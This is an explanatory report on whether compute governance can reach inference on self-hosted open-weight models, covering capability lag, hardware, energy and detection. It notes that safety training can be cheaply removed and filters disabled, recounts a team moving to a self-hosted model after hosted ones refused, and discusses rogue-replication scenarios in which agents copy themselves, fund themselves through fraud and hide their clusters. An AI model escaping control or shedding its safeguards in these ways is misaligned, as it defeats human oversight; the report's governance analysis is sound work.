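# Whether compute governance can reach inference on self-hosted models

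## What is compute governance, and what is lost when a model runs on private hardware?

Compute governance means using control of computing chips, or knowledge of where they are and what they are doing, to influence who builds AI systems and how people use them. "Compute" refers both to the hardware and to the calculation it performs, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Governments already use this approach. In October 2022, the United States prohibited sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), and the EU's AI Act now singles out models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such measures affect large organisations with large machines, but it is less clear how they affect someone who downloads a finished model and runs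 it privately.

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training the model, which they do more or less once. During training, a computer passes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's predictions are good. Inference happens each time someone gives the trained model a prompt and a computer uses the weights to produce an answer, one token at a time.

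Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers, while others publish them. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) calls a model "open-weight" if third parties may download, run and adapt its weights. Gomes distinguishes this from fully open-source software and from remote access through an API, which lets a customer's program send requests to a provider's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

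### Three places to run a model

A user of a hosted service such as ChatGPT exchanges text with the provider and has no access to the model's weights. A user can instead rent a server from a cloud company, copy open weights onto it and administer it, or run the model on a computer they own. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio have made it easy to run models on a personal computer. Gomes notes that they run compressed versions of open models on consumer hardware, without the cloud or the monitoring that goes with it. Renting and owning both count as self-hosting because the user runs the model without going through a model provider.

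*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a model's host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. According to the paper, the host can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add the ability to know who the customers are. If the model runs on a rented machine, however, a cloud company is still present and can do some of what the host could.

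| A hosted provider can | On a rented machine | On a personal computer |
|---|---|---|
| Log prompts and answers | Only if the cloud company looks inside the customer's server | Only the user can |
| Filter requests and outputs | The user decides whether a filter runs | The user decides whether a filter runs |
| Limit the rate of use | The cloud company can cap chips and hours | The hardware sets the only limit |
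| Identify the user | The cloud company holds account and payment details | Nobody holds an account; a shop may have a record of sale |
| Ban the user | The cloud company can close the account, but the user can take the weights elsewhere | Nobody can |
| Patch or withdraw the model | Nobody can force it | Nobody can force it |

On a rented machine, the remaining controls are mostly identifying the customer and shutting off access. Sastry and colleagues compare the cloud company to the host of a website that sells illegal drugs, who can take down the server even if the site's operators are anonymous. They note that the content of the work is harder to monitor because cloud customers expect "tenant" privacy, an assurance that the company is not reading or stealing what they do, and routine inspection of prompts would breach it.

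The word "filter" is used for two kinds of safeguard. The first is a separate program that screens what goes into the model or what comes out. Hosted services usually run such programs, and a developer can publish them along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for a user to disable. The second is the model's own trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. This tendency comes with the weights, but a user can train it away. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one graphics processor to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

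A developer can roll back a hosted model, but not the copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues observe that the company has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million monthly downloads. A model hub, a website that distributes weights, can delete its copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual malicious users, which seems right, but deletion does not affect copies already on people's disks.

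Losing control over how a model is used does not always reduce safety. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the best-known model hub, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the hosted models they tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team finished the job on a self-hosted copy of GLM 5.2, an open model. Self-hosting also kept the evidence inside the company. The lack of a filter would have helped an attacker just as much, and Hugging Face recommended both keeping the safeguards on hosted systems and having a vetted self-hosted model in reserve.

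Developers of open models can still learn something about how their models are modified and used. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that link a modified model to its source, studies of modified versions on public hubs, and conclusions drawn from abuse of comparable hosted systems. These methods can reveal kinds of misuse, but they do not identify who is running a private copy or stop that person.

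### Why compute looked governable

The standard argument that hardware is easier to control than model weights comes from Sastry and colleagues, a group drawn from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which is very easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object, and while one person is using its capacity nobody else can. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. All four claims are persuasive about the training of large models.

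Large computing clusters are easier to detect than small ones because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and there were only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Buildings like these need permits and power lines, and they appear on satellite images, though Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a building does not reveal which models are inside. Inference for millions of customers also fills data centres, so it looks similar from outside. But a single copy of a model needs little hardware, and a graphics card at home draws about as much power running one as it does running a game. Sastry and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running a single copy.

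Some private users accidentally reveal that they are running models. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) found that the number of Ollama servers strangers could reach over the internet was growing rapidly, and that many were on cloud machines. Part of the cause is a default setting in Docker, a common tool for installing server software, which can open a service to every network the machine is on. The owners also rarely upgraded these servers, which suggests that self-hosters may not install safety patches voluntarily. Such scans cannot detect someone who runs a model without exposing it to the network.

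The next property is excludability. A person must possess or rent an AI chip to use it, and whoever possesses it can cut the renter off. Denying access works against a would-be trainer who needs thousands of data-centre chips and has few places to get them, but it works poorly against inference on hardware that the user already has. The American export controls that Sastry and colleagues describe, for example, deliberately left out consumer devices such as gaming chips. Sastry and colleagues also rated the trained model on their four properties, scoring it low for detectability and medium for excludability. Publishing the weights presumably lowers excludability further.

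The supply chain is as narrow as Sastry and colleagues say. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. This property applies to inference better than the others do, because a handful of firms also supply the chips in consumer machines, and a government could in principle regulate their future products. That would not give it control over chips already sold. Sastry and colleagues did not expect any single actor to control most of the inference capacity in phones and similar devices.

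### The arithmetic of training and inference

Quantifiability is where the contrast becomes stark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to count training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Or, for an ordinary large language model, the developer can use

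training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%, which is reasonable to ask of a company that has planned, paid for and logged the whole computation.

Inference has an equally simple rule. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the cost is about

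inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) bases its analysis of serving costs on the same figure of 2 FLOP per parameter. The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, uses two of its eight. The remaining experts take up memory but do no arithmetic for that token.

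A model with 30 billion active parameters uses 2 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^4, or 6 × 10^14, FLOP to generate a long answer of 10,000 tokens. A user would have to request roughly 17 billion such answers to use as much compute as one training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* that the rule of thumb omits the computation needed for attention, the operation that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. This computation grows with the square of the length. For a hypothetical model of this size with 64 layers and internal vectors 5,120 numbers wide, their formula adds about 11% to the total for a 10,000-token answer and would roughly double it at 100,000 tokens. Neither increase changes the conclusion. Across the 19 open models they tested, accuracy on the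 easier mathematics benchmarks levelled off below 10^16 FLOP per question, a billionth of the EU threshold, though accuracy on harder problems kept improving with more computation.

At the speed the European Commission assumes in its worked examples, 20,000 H100 chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days, and a single H100 could do the arithmetic for our answer in a little over a second. A home machine is slower, mainly because it must fetch the active weights from memory for every token. By Erdil's formula, a card that reads one terabyte a second, with the 30 billion active weights compressed to 15 gigabytes, would need about two and a half minutes for the same answer. Answering questions continuously, it would take some 79,000 years to reach the threshold.

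Inference still uses a lot of compute in total. Setting the two formulas equal shows that a model's users match its training compute once they have processed three times as many tokens as its developer trained it on. Popular models pass that point. Erdil reports that cumulative inference costs have become comparable to training costs or have overtaken them, and Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that inference made up 90% of its cloud division's workload. But this total consists of many small jobs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) points out that training gains greatly from having its chips in one data centre, while inference spreads easily across locations. A regulator who could once look for a long computation in a few buildings must now look for short ones almost anywhere. The compute used by each job is easy to calculate from its token count, but on private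 hardware only the user has that count.

Ord also gives the best reason to doubt that this settles the matter. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each question, and OpenAI has shown one model using 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model. If the most dangerous abilities need that much, open weights become less useful to small users, who must pay for the inference themselves. At that scale, our home card would take about seventeen days to produce each answer. A user who wanted answers sooner would rent many chips, which would involve a cloud company again. How much protection this gives depends on which harmful tasks need heavy inference and how quickly the cost of inference falls.

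Sastry and colleagues, who are among the leading advocates of compute governance, write that it could not reliably reach the hardware needed to run a few copies of a low-compute model. They recommend excluding small-scale computing anyway, largely to protect privacy. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls present practice "a governance of training" and examines twenty mechanisms that would apply to inference instead. Fifteen of them already have a technical basis in commercial use, but that readiness assumes cooperation from a deployer who runs the model for others, whereas a self-hoster is both deployer and user.

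Six levers might still influence what happens on private hardware. Training-compute thresholds impose duties on a developer before anyone downloads the model. Export controls restrict where chips, and perhaps weights, may go. Release decisions determine whether the weights become public and what abilities they contain. Identity checks let cloud companies and chip sellers know who their customers are. Chip-level mechanisms would make the hardware report or block certain work. Laws on conduct punish harmful acts regardless of which computer was used.

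## How capable are the models people can run themselves?

The best model that anyone could download at the start of December 2026 was about three months behind the best one on public sale. Models small enough for a gaming computer were further behind, probably by most of a year. Researchers usually measure this lag by working out how long ago a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights) first scored as well as the open-weight model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. A government can use the lag to estimate how long after an ability appears on hosted services, where a provider can still withdraw it, it will spread to machines where nobody can.

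### How researchers measure the lag

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over several years. On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

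Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, but it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. The lag measures how quickly open developers catch up if it is taken at release, and how old the best freely available ability has become if it is taken later. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

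The gap between open-weight and closed models can briefly become very small. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on October 23, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But the public could not download the weights for another twelve days, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had advanced the closed frontier again.

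Averages over several models are steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 the group found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

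The most detailed tests concern cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks of novice to expert difficulty, with five attempts at each. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It made no special effort to get the best out of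 the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag using a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scores 160 on this index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models score 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. The estimated lag is longer than AISI's largely because Epoch AI counted back from October, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Counting from the release, as AISI does, gives a lag of roughly four or five months, which agrees quite well with AISI's result.

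According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), open models' lag behind closed ones had broadly held by December. Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, even though Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A constant lag is not very reassuring when closed models improve quickly. In spring 2026 they made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen in long attacks of this kind, and before the end of the year anyone with enough hardware could run a model of similar ability.

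### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they count from different dates and partly because the lag varies by subject. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

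The measured gap also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or because copies are all over the web, or on similar questions, which raises scores faster than general ability. Closed developers can do the same, so the comparison suggests only that open models gain more from it. Old benchmarks also make the gap look smaller, because once the leading models score close to 100%, they have little room to improve while others catch up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore divides the history of open models into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each.

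Small models are especially prone to this kind of tuning, as Epoch AI warned when it measured them in August 2025. Its data include an example. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions in December 2024, ahead of the 54% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored six months before. But on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Phi-4 rated below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had scored only 31% on the science questions. Voters reward style as well as accuracy, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone judging by the science score alone would have badly overestimated how much people would like using Phi-4.

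The gap between open-weight and closed models also seems larger in practical work than on benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. No model reliably met the group's standards. Closed models did fairly well on clearly specified tasks such as coding, but open-weight models struggled even with those. Three months is therefore best read as the short end of the range.

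### What hardware the models need

Whether someone can run a model at home depends mostly on memory, because the model runs quickly only if all its weights fit in fast memory. With the common compression to four bits per weight, each billion parameters takes up half a gigabyte, and the text the model is processing takes up some more. Current models fall into three classes.

| Hardware | Example | Total parameters | Memory for compressed weights |
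|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer graphics card, with 24 to 32 GB | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 35 billion | About 18 GB |
| A workstation with 256 GB or more | Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 397 billion | About 200 GB |
| A server, or several, full of data-centre cards | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | About 1,500 GB |

The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second number in their names gives the active parameters in billions. A large model with few active parameters suits a workstation, which has plenty of memory but computes slowly compared with a data centre.

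For the first class, Epoch AI's August 2025 study is still the main evidence. It found that open models that fit on a single top gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. For example, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time in July 2025, just ahead of the 52 that OpenAI's o1 had scored when it came out in December 2024.

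Epoch AI's list of its work on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, contains no newer estimate for a single card, but scores Epoch published in May allow a rough one. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, released in February 2026, scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. A gap of about ten months is within the old range. The margin of error on the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151, which could shift the estimate by months. The score is also for the version that Alibaba hosts, and a compressed copy at home may do slightly worse.

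Using a workstation added little capability. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen scored 146.1, about one point more than the small Qwen, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which followed in April, scored 151.6. People who want a model close to the frontier usually need the third class of hardware.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newest Kimi as "3T-class", or about three trillion parameters. Its compressed weights would fill at least 19 Nvidia H100 cards, which hold 80 gigabytes each, or a smaller number of newer cards. Ergo, a smaller model with 1.1 trillion parameters, would just fit on one server with eight H100s. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so individuals normally rent one by the hour from a cloud company. Identity checks on cloud customers could therefore apply to many people who run the strongest open models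 privately, but not to someone using a gaming card they already own.

Many users of these very large models will not self-host. Three days after Moonshot launched the previous Kimi in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights lets other organisations host the model on their own machines. Those organisations' customers are under a provider's control, though they can look for another provider with looser rules.

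A user can still run a model that is too large for their machine's memory by leaving most of the weights on a disk and reading in the ones each token requires. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token, or about 27 gigabytes when compressed, and a fast drive reads perhaps ten gigabytes a second, so an answer of 10,000 tokens would take nearly eight hours. That is too slow for conversation or for an agent that must take hundreds of steps, but it might be acceptable for a single question.

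### When running a model costs more than getting it

The cost of heavy inference may limit what small users can do with open weights. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a case where training levels off at about the scale of GPT-5 and better results come from using a hundred times more computation on each task. Inference would then make up most of the cost of using a model at scale, so free weights would save relatively little. The same stock of chips could also handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Ord concludes that the benefits and risks of open weights would shrink somewhat.

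Ord makes an exception for people who want very good results on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. They can afford heavy inference because they rarely need it. A model that fails at such a task with ordinary use may succeed with much more computation, so more models could help them. This leaves open how many harms are of this kind and how many need large-scale computing.

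Extra inference cannot make up for every weakness in a model. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much training, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. GLM-5.2 seems to have reached a similar limit in AISI's network test. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the attack and then stalled, although each run could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going.

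The rapid fall in the cost of any particular ability is a bigger problem for Ord's argument. AISI found that, on cybersecurity tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. A hundred times as much computation at DeepSeek's price would cost $28, a little over twice the price of Claude Opus 4.5. The difference was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

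These are advertised prices for hosted services, which keep their chips busy by serving many customers at once. A person who rents a whole server for private use also pays for the time it sits idle. The discount is also smaller at the frontier. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, the cost of a task generally drops steeply once an open model can do it, while closed models are used for more valuable tasks. Ord's point is therefore strongest for the newest abilities and becomes weaker as they age.

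Heavy inference on a gaming card mainly requires time. Generating each token with Qwen3.5 35B-A3B means reading about 1.5 gigabytes of compressed weights. A card that reads a terabyte a second could in theory generate 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for a whole network attack, in under two days. Real software is slower, but the owner can leave it running. The small model's ability is more likely to limit the owner than the price of computation.

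There is already a real example of Ord's exception. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 of computing each, after Mozilla had published the fixes but before it had delivered them to users. Although that would be a lot to pay for a conversation with a chatbot, it is very little for a way into a browser with 200 million users.

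## Which harms need enough computing to be noticed?

Someone who wants to misuse a self-hosted model may need only one good answer, or may need thousands of agents running for weeks. Outsiders cannot read a self-hoster's prompts, so an authority looking for misuse would have to infer it from electricity use, chip purchases, cloud bills or network traffic. Whether it could depends on how much computing the harm requires.

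### Harms that need only a few answers

Generating abusive images takes very little computation. In autumn 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces sexual images of children and works to remove them, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. A gaming card can make an image in a few seconds, and even at ten seconds each, one card could have produced the whole month's images in under two and a half days. The charity found these images because people had shared them, and it warned that offenders could download the software and use it offline without being detected.

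Advice on building a weapon may take even less computation, and the main question is how much it helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this in a real laboratory. Of the 153 participants, all with little laboratory experience, 77 had AI models as well as the internet and 76 had the internet alone. They worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

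Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

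This is only moderately reassuring, even about the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The real task would also be harder, because participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and more skilled users might have got more out of it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

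Models have also improved a lot since then. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, scored only slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which fits on a gaming graphics card. The trial may therefore give a rough idea of how much help a novice could get from a home computer today, if the small model knows as much biology as o3 did, which is doubtful. It is weak evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro and other large open models that are now far more capable than o3.

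The heaviest AI user in the trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran several open models on a server with eight H100 cards, one request at a time, and the slowest generated 71 tokens a second. At that speed, 1.4 million tokens would take about five and a half hours. Gomes lists a cap on computation by unverified chips as a safeguard against both large-scale cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a cap might restrain a large hacking campaign, but any cap that left a computer usable would also allow a few hours of advice.

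### Harms that need one machine for days

Personalised fraud takes more computation because the fraudster needs a new message for every victim. In 2024 Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link, to 101 volunteers. The click rate was 12% for generic messages, 54% for messages written by human experts, and 54% for messages from AI tools that looked up each person and wrote to them without human help. The study used hosted models, but small open models have since overtaken those models on general benchmarks.

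Suppose that researching one person and writing to them takes 10,000 tokens. The home card in our earlier example could in theory generate that many in two and a half minutes, so it could research and write to more than 10,000 people in three weeks. Harassing one person for the same three weeks would need a small fraction of that computing.

A large influence operation can generate its text with little computing. The cloud company Lambda measured 1,408 tokens a second from the open model Kimi K2.6 on one server with eight Nvidia B200 cards. That server could write a million posts of 100 tokens each in about 20 hours. There is some evidence that propagandists benefit from using AI to write. Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with links to Russian propaganda that started using AI to write its articles in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and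 in an experiment the articles remained persuasive. Believable accounts and an audience are harder to obtain than text, and neither requires AI chips.

### How much hardware and electricity agents need

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes a command, a program runs it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. On average, an agent took 4.3 minutes to complete a request and called its model about nine times. The models typically generated 34 to 47 tokens a second, and the paper's totals imply about 520 tokens per call. The agents were therefore generating text for only about half the time, and spent much of the rest waiting for programs to finish.

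Agents can share a server while they wait, and the operator gains even more by handling many requests together, which is called batching. Each time a chip fetches the model's weights from memory, it can apply them to many requests. The eight H100 cards that Yang and Armour tested drew 1.7 to 3.2 kilowatts when handling one request at a time. At full load, they generated 11 times as much text for 1.5 times the power. A hundred agents therefore need far less than a hundred times the hardware of one.

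Two measurements give a rough range for the number of agents per server. Lambda served 32 requests at once, which works out to 44 tokens a second each, about the speed that Zhu and colleagues recorded. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes 384 simultaneous agent sessions on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 cards. The estimates are far apart partly because the models and chips differ, and partly because agent sessions include waiting time, while Lambda's requests were always active.

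Chips of this generation draw roughly a kilowatt each. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that serving a model uses about 1.7 times as much energy as the chips alone, because of cooling, idle capacity and the rest of the computer. A busy eight-chip server therefore accounts for about 14 kilowatts. The table uses the same factor throughout, which probably overstates the figure for a home computer.

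| Continuous use | AI chips | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, small model | 1 gaming card | About 1 kW | An average American home uses about 1.2 kW |
| One user, large model | 8 | 3 to 5 kW | An electric oven |
| 100 agents | 8 to 32 | 14 to 54 kW | A large American house can draw up to about 48 kW |
| 10,000 agents | About 220 to 2,500 | 0.4 to 4.3 MW | A small data centre, or 300 to 3,500 American homes |

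By the lower estimate, a household could power 100 agents, although its electricity use would be about 11 times the average. A British house with a 100-amp fuse could also power them, since the fuse allows about 23 kilowatts. Ten thousand agents in one place would need an industrial electricity connection. Even by the higher estimate, they would use only about a sixth as much power as the 25 megawatts that Sastry and colleagues gave for a cluster of 20,000 H100 cards.

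### Harms that need many machines

Hacking needs a lot of computing only when the attacker has many targets. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its models to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. The company found the campaign by examining activity on its own service, which it could not have done if the group had self-hosted a model.

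A self-hosted campaign of that size would need little hardware. AISI limited each simulated attack to 100 million tokens. If that limit covers both the text a model reads and the text it writes, Lambda's server, which handled 7,046 tokens a second counted the same way, could reach it in about four hours. Thirty attempts would take the server about five days.

Attacking a thousand networks in a week would take about 190 B200 cards at the same speed. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports a much higher rate of nearly 4,000 tokens a second per card, which presumably also includes text the model reads. At that rate, the attack would take about 40 cards. These figures assume one attempt per network, and a real attacker might need several. A mass search for software flaws could need a similar amount of computing. Ament and colleagues reported a cost of $1,000 for each Firefox exploit.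 At that price, a hundred exploits would cost $100,000 in computing, which would not be an unusual bill for a software company.

The largest populations of agents exist only in forecasts, mostly of "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves to new machines and obtain the money or computing they need without human control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports experiments in which models copied themselves from machine to machine, but notes that the most capable models may require specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. For example, Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) describes running Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on a server with eight B300 cards, so an agent using it could not simply move to a gaming computer.

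METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analysed rogue replication in 2024 and found no decisive barrier to it happening on a large scale. It reasoned that agents could earn money through online fraud and get computing through shell companies or by buying gaming graphics cards. It also thought that competent agents could hide most of their clusters from the authorities. METR was considering what future agents might do and had not observed a population of rogue agents.

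*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches from *AI 2027*, imagines about 100,000 rogue agents by November 2026 and a million in early 2027. November passed without public evidence of anything like this. By the estimates above, 100,000 agents would need between 2,100 and 25,000 AI chips, and a million would need ten times as many. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) estimates that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips in four years. The smaller population would therefore use less than 0.2% of them and the larger one less than 2%.

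Obtaining even that share could be difficult. Rogue agents would have to compete with legitimate businesses that can also make money from the chips, and cloud companies could close the agents' accounts. But the agents would be easier to hide if they spread out. Running 100,000 of them in one building might use more than 40 megawatts, while the same number running on 3,000 rented servers in many countries would look like 3,000 ordinary customers.

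### What hidden cryptocurrency mining reveals about detection

Cryptocurrency miners also run power-hungry chips day and night, and some have good reason to hide. In May 2021, police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham, England, that they suspected was a cannabis farm. They had noticed wiring, ventilation ducts and frequent visitors, and a drone had detected a lot of heat. Inside they found about 100 computers mining Bitcoin with stolen electricity. The police could detect the heat from outside, but they could not tell from it what was using the power.

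Electricity theft also exposed many miners in Malaysia. The country's main electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, said in 2025 that it had found nearly 14,000 premises using stolen power for mining since 2020, at a cost of more than $1 billion. A supplier can discover theft by comparing the power it sends to an area with what its customers' meters record. This comparison would not reveal someone who pays for the electricity. One gaming card running at its limit all day uses about 14 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car uses to drive 40 miles.

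China's experience is more discouraging for detection. After the government banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of the world's mining at zero in July and August, then at more than 20% in September. The estimates rely on miners' internet addresses, and miners may have hidden their locations at first, so the figures do not prove that mining stopped and restarted. But they do suggest that about a fifth of the world's mining continued in China despite the ban and the country's extensive surveillance. That much mining probably used around two gigawatts, more than 400 times our higher estimate for 10,000 agents.

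Cryptocurrency mining should be easier to detect than misuse of AI. A miner's income depends on the amount of computation, so serious miners need many machines and have to keep them running. A fraudster can stop once the messages are written, and someone who wants advice on a weapon may need only an afternoon of computing.

Network traffic is also a better signal of mining than of self-hosted inference. Most miners join a pool that shares out work and rewards, and their machines regularly exchange recognisable messages with it. A self-hosted model needs no such contact. Its user can download the weights once, which for a small model are about the size of a video game, and then disconnect from the internet. Agents that attack other computers do have to communicate with them, but the victim is better placed than an internet provider to recognise the attack. The text generated by 10,000 agents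 would take up only about 14 megabits a second, roughly the same as streaming three high-definition films at once.

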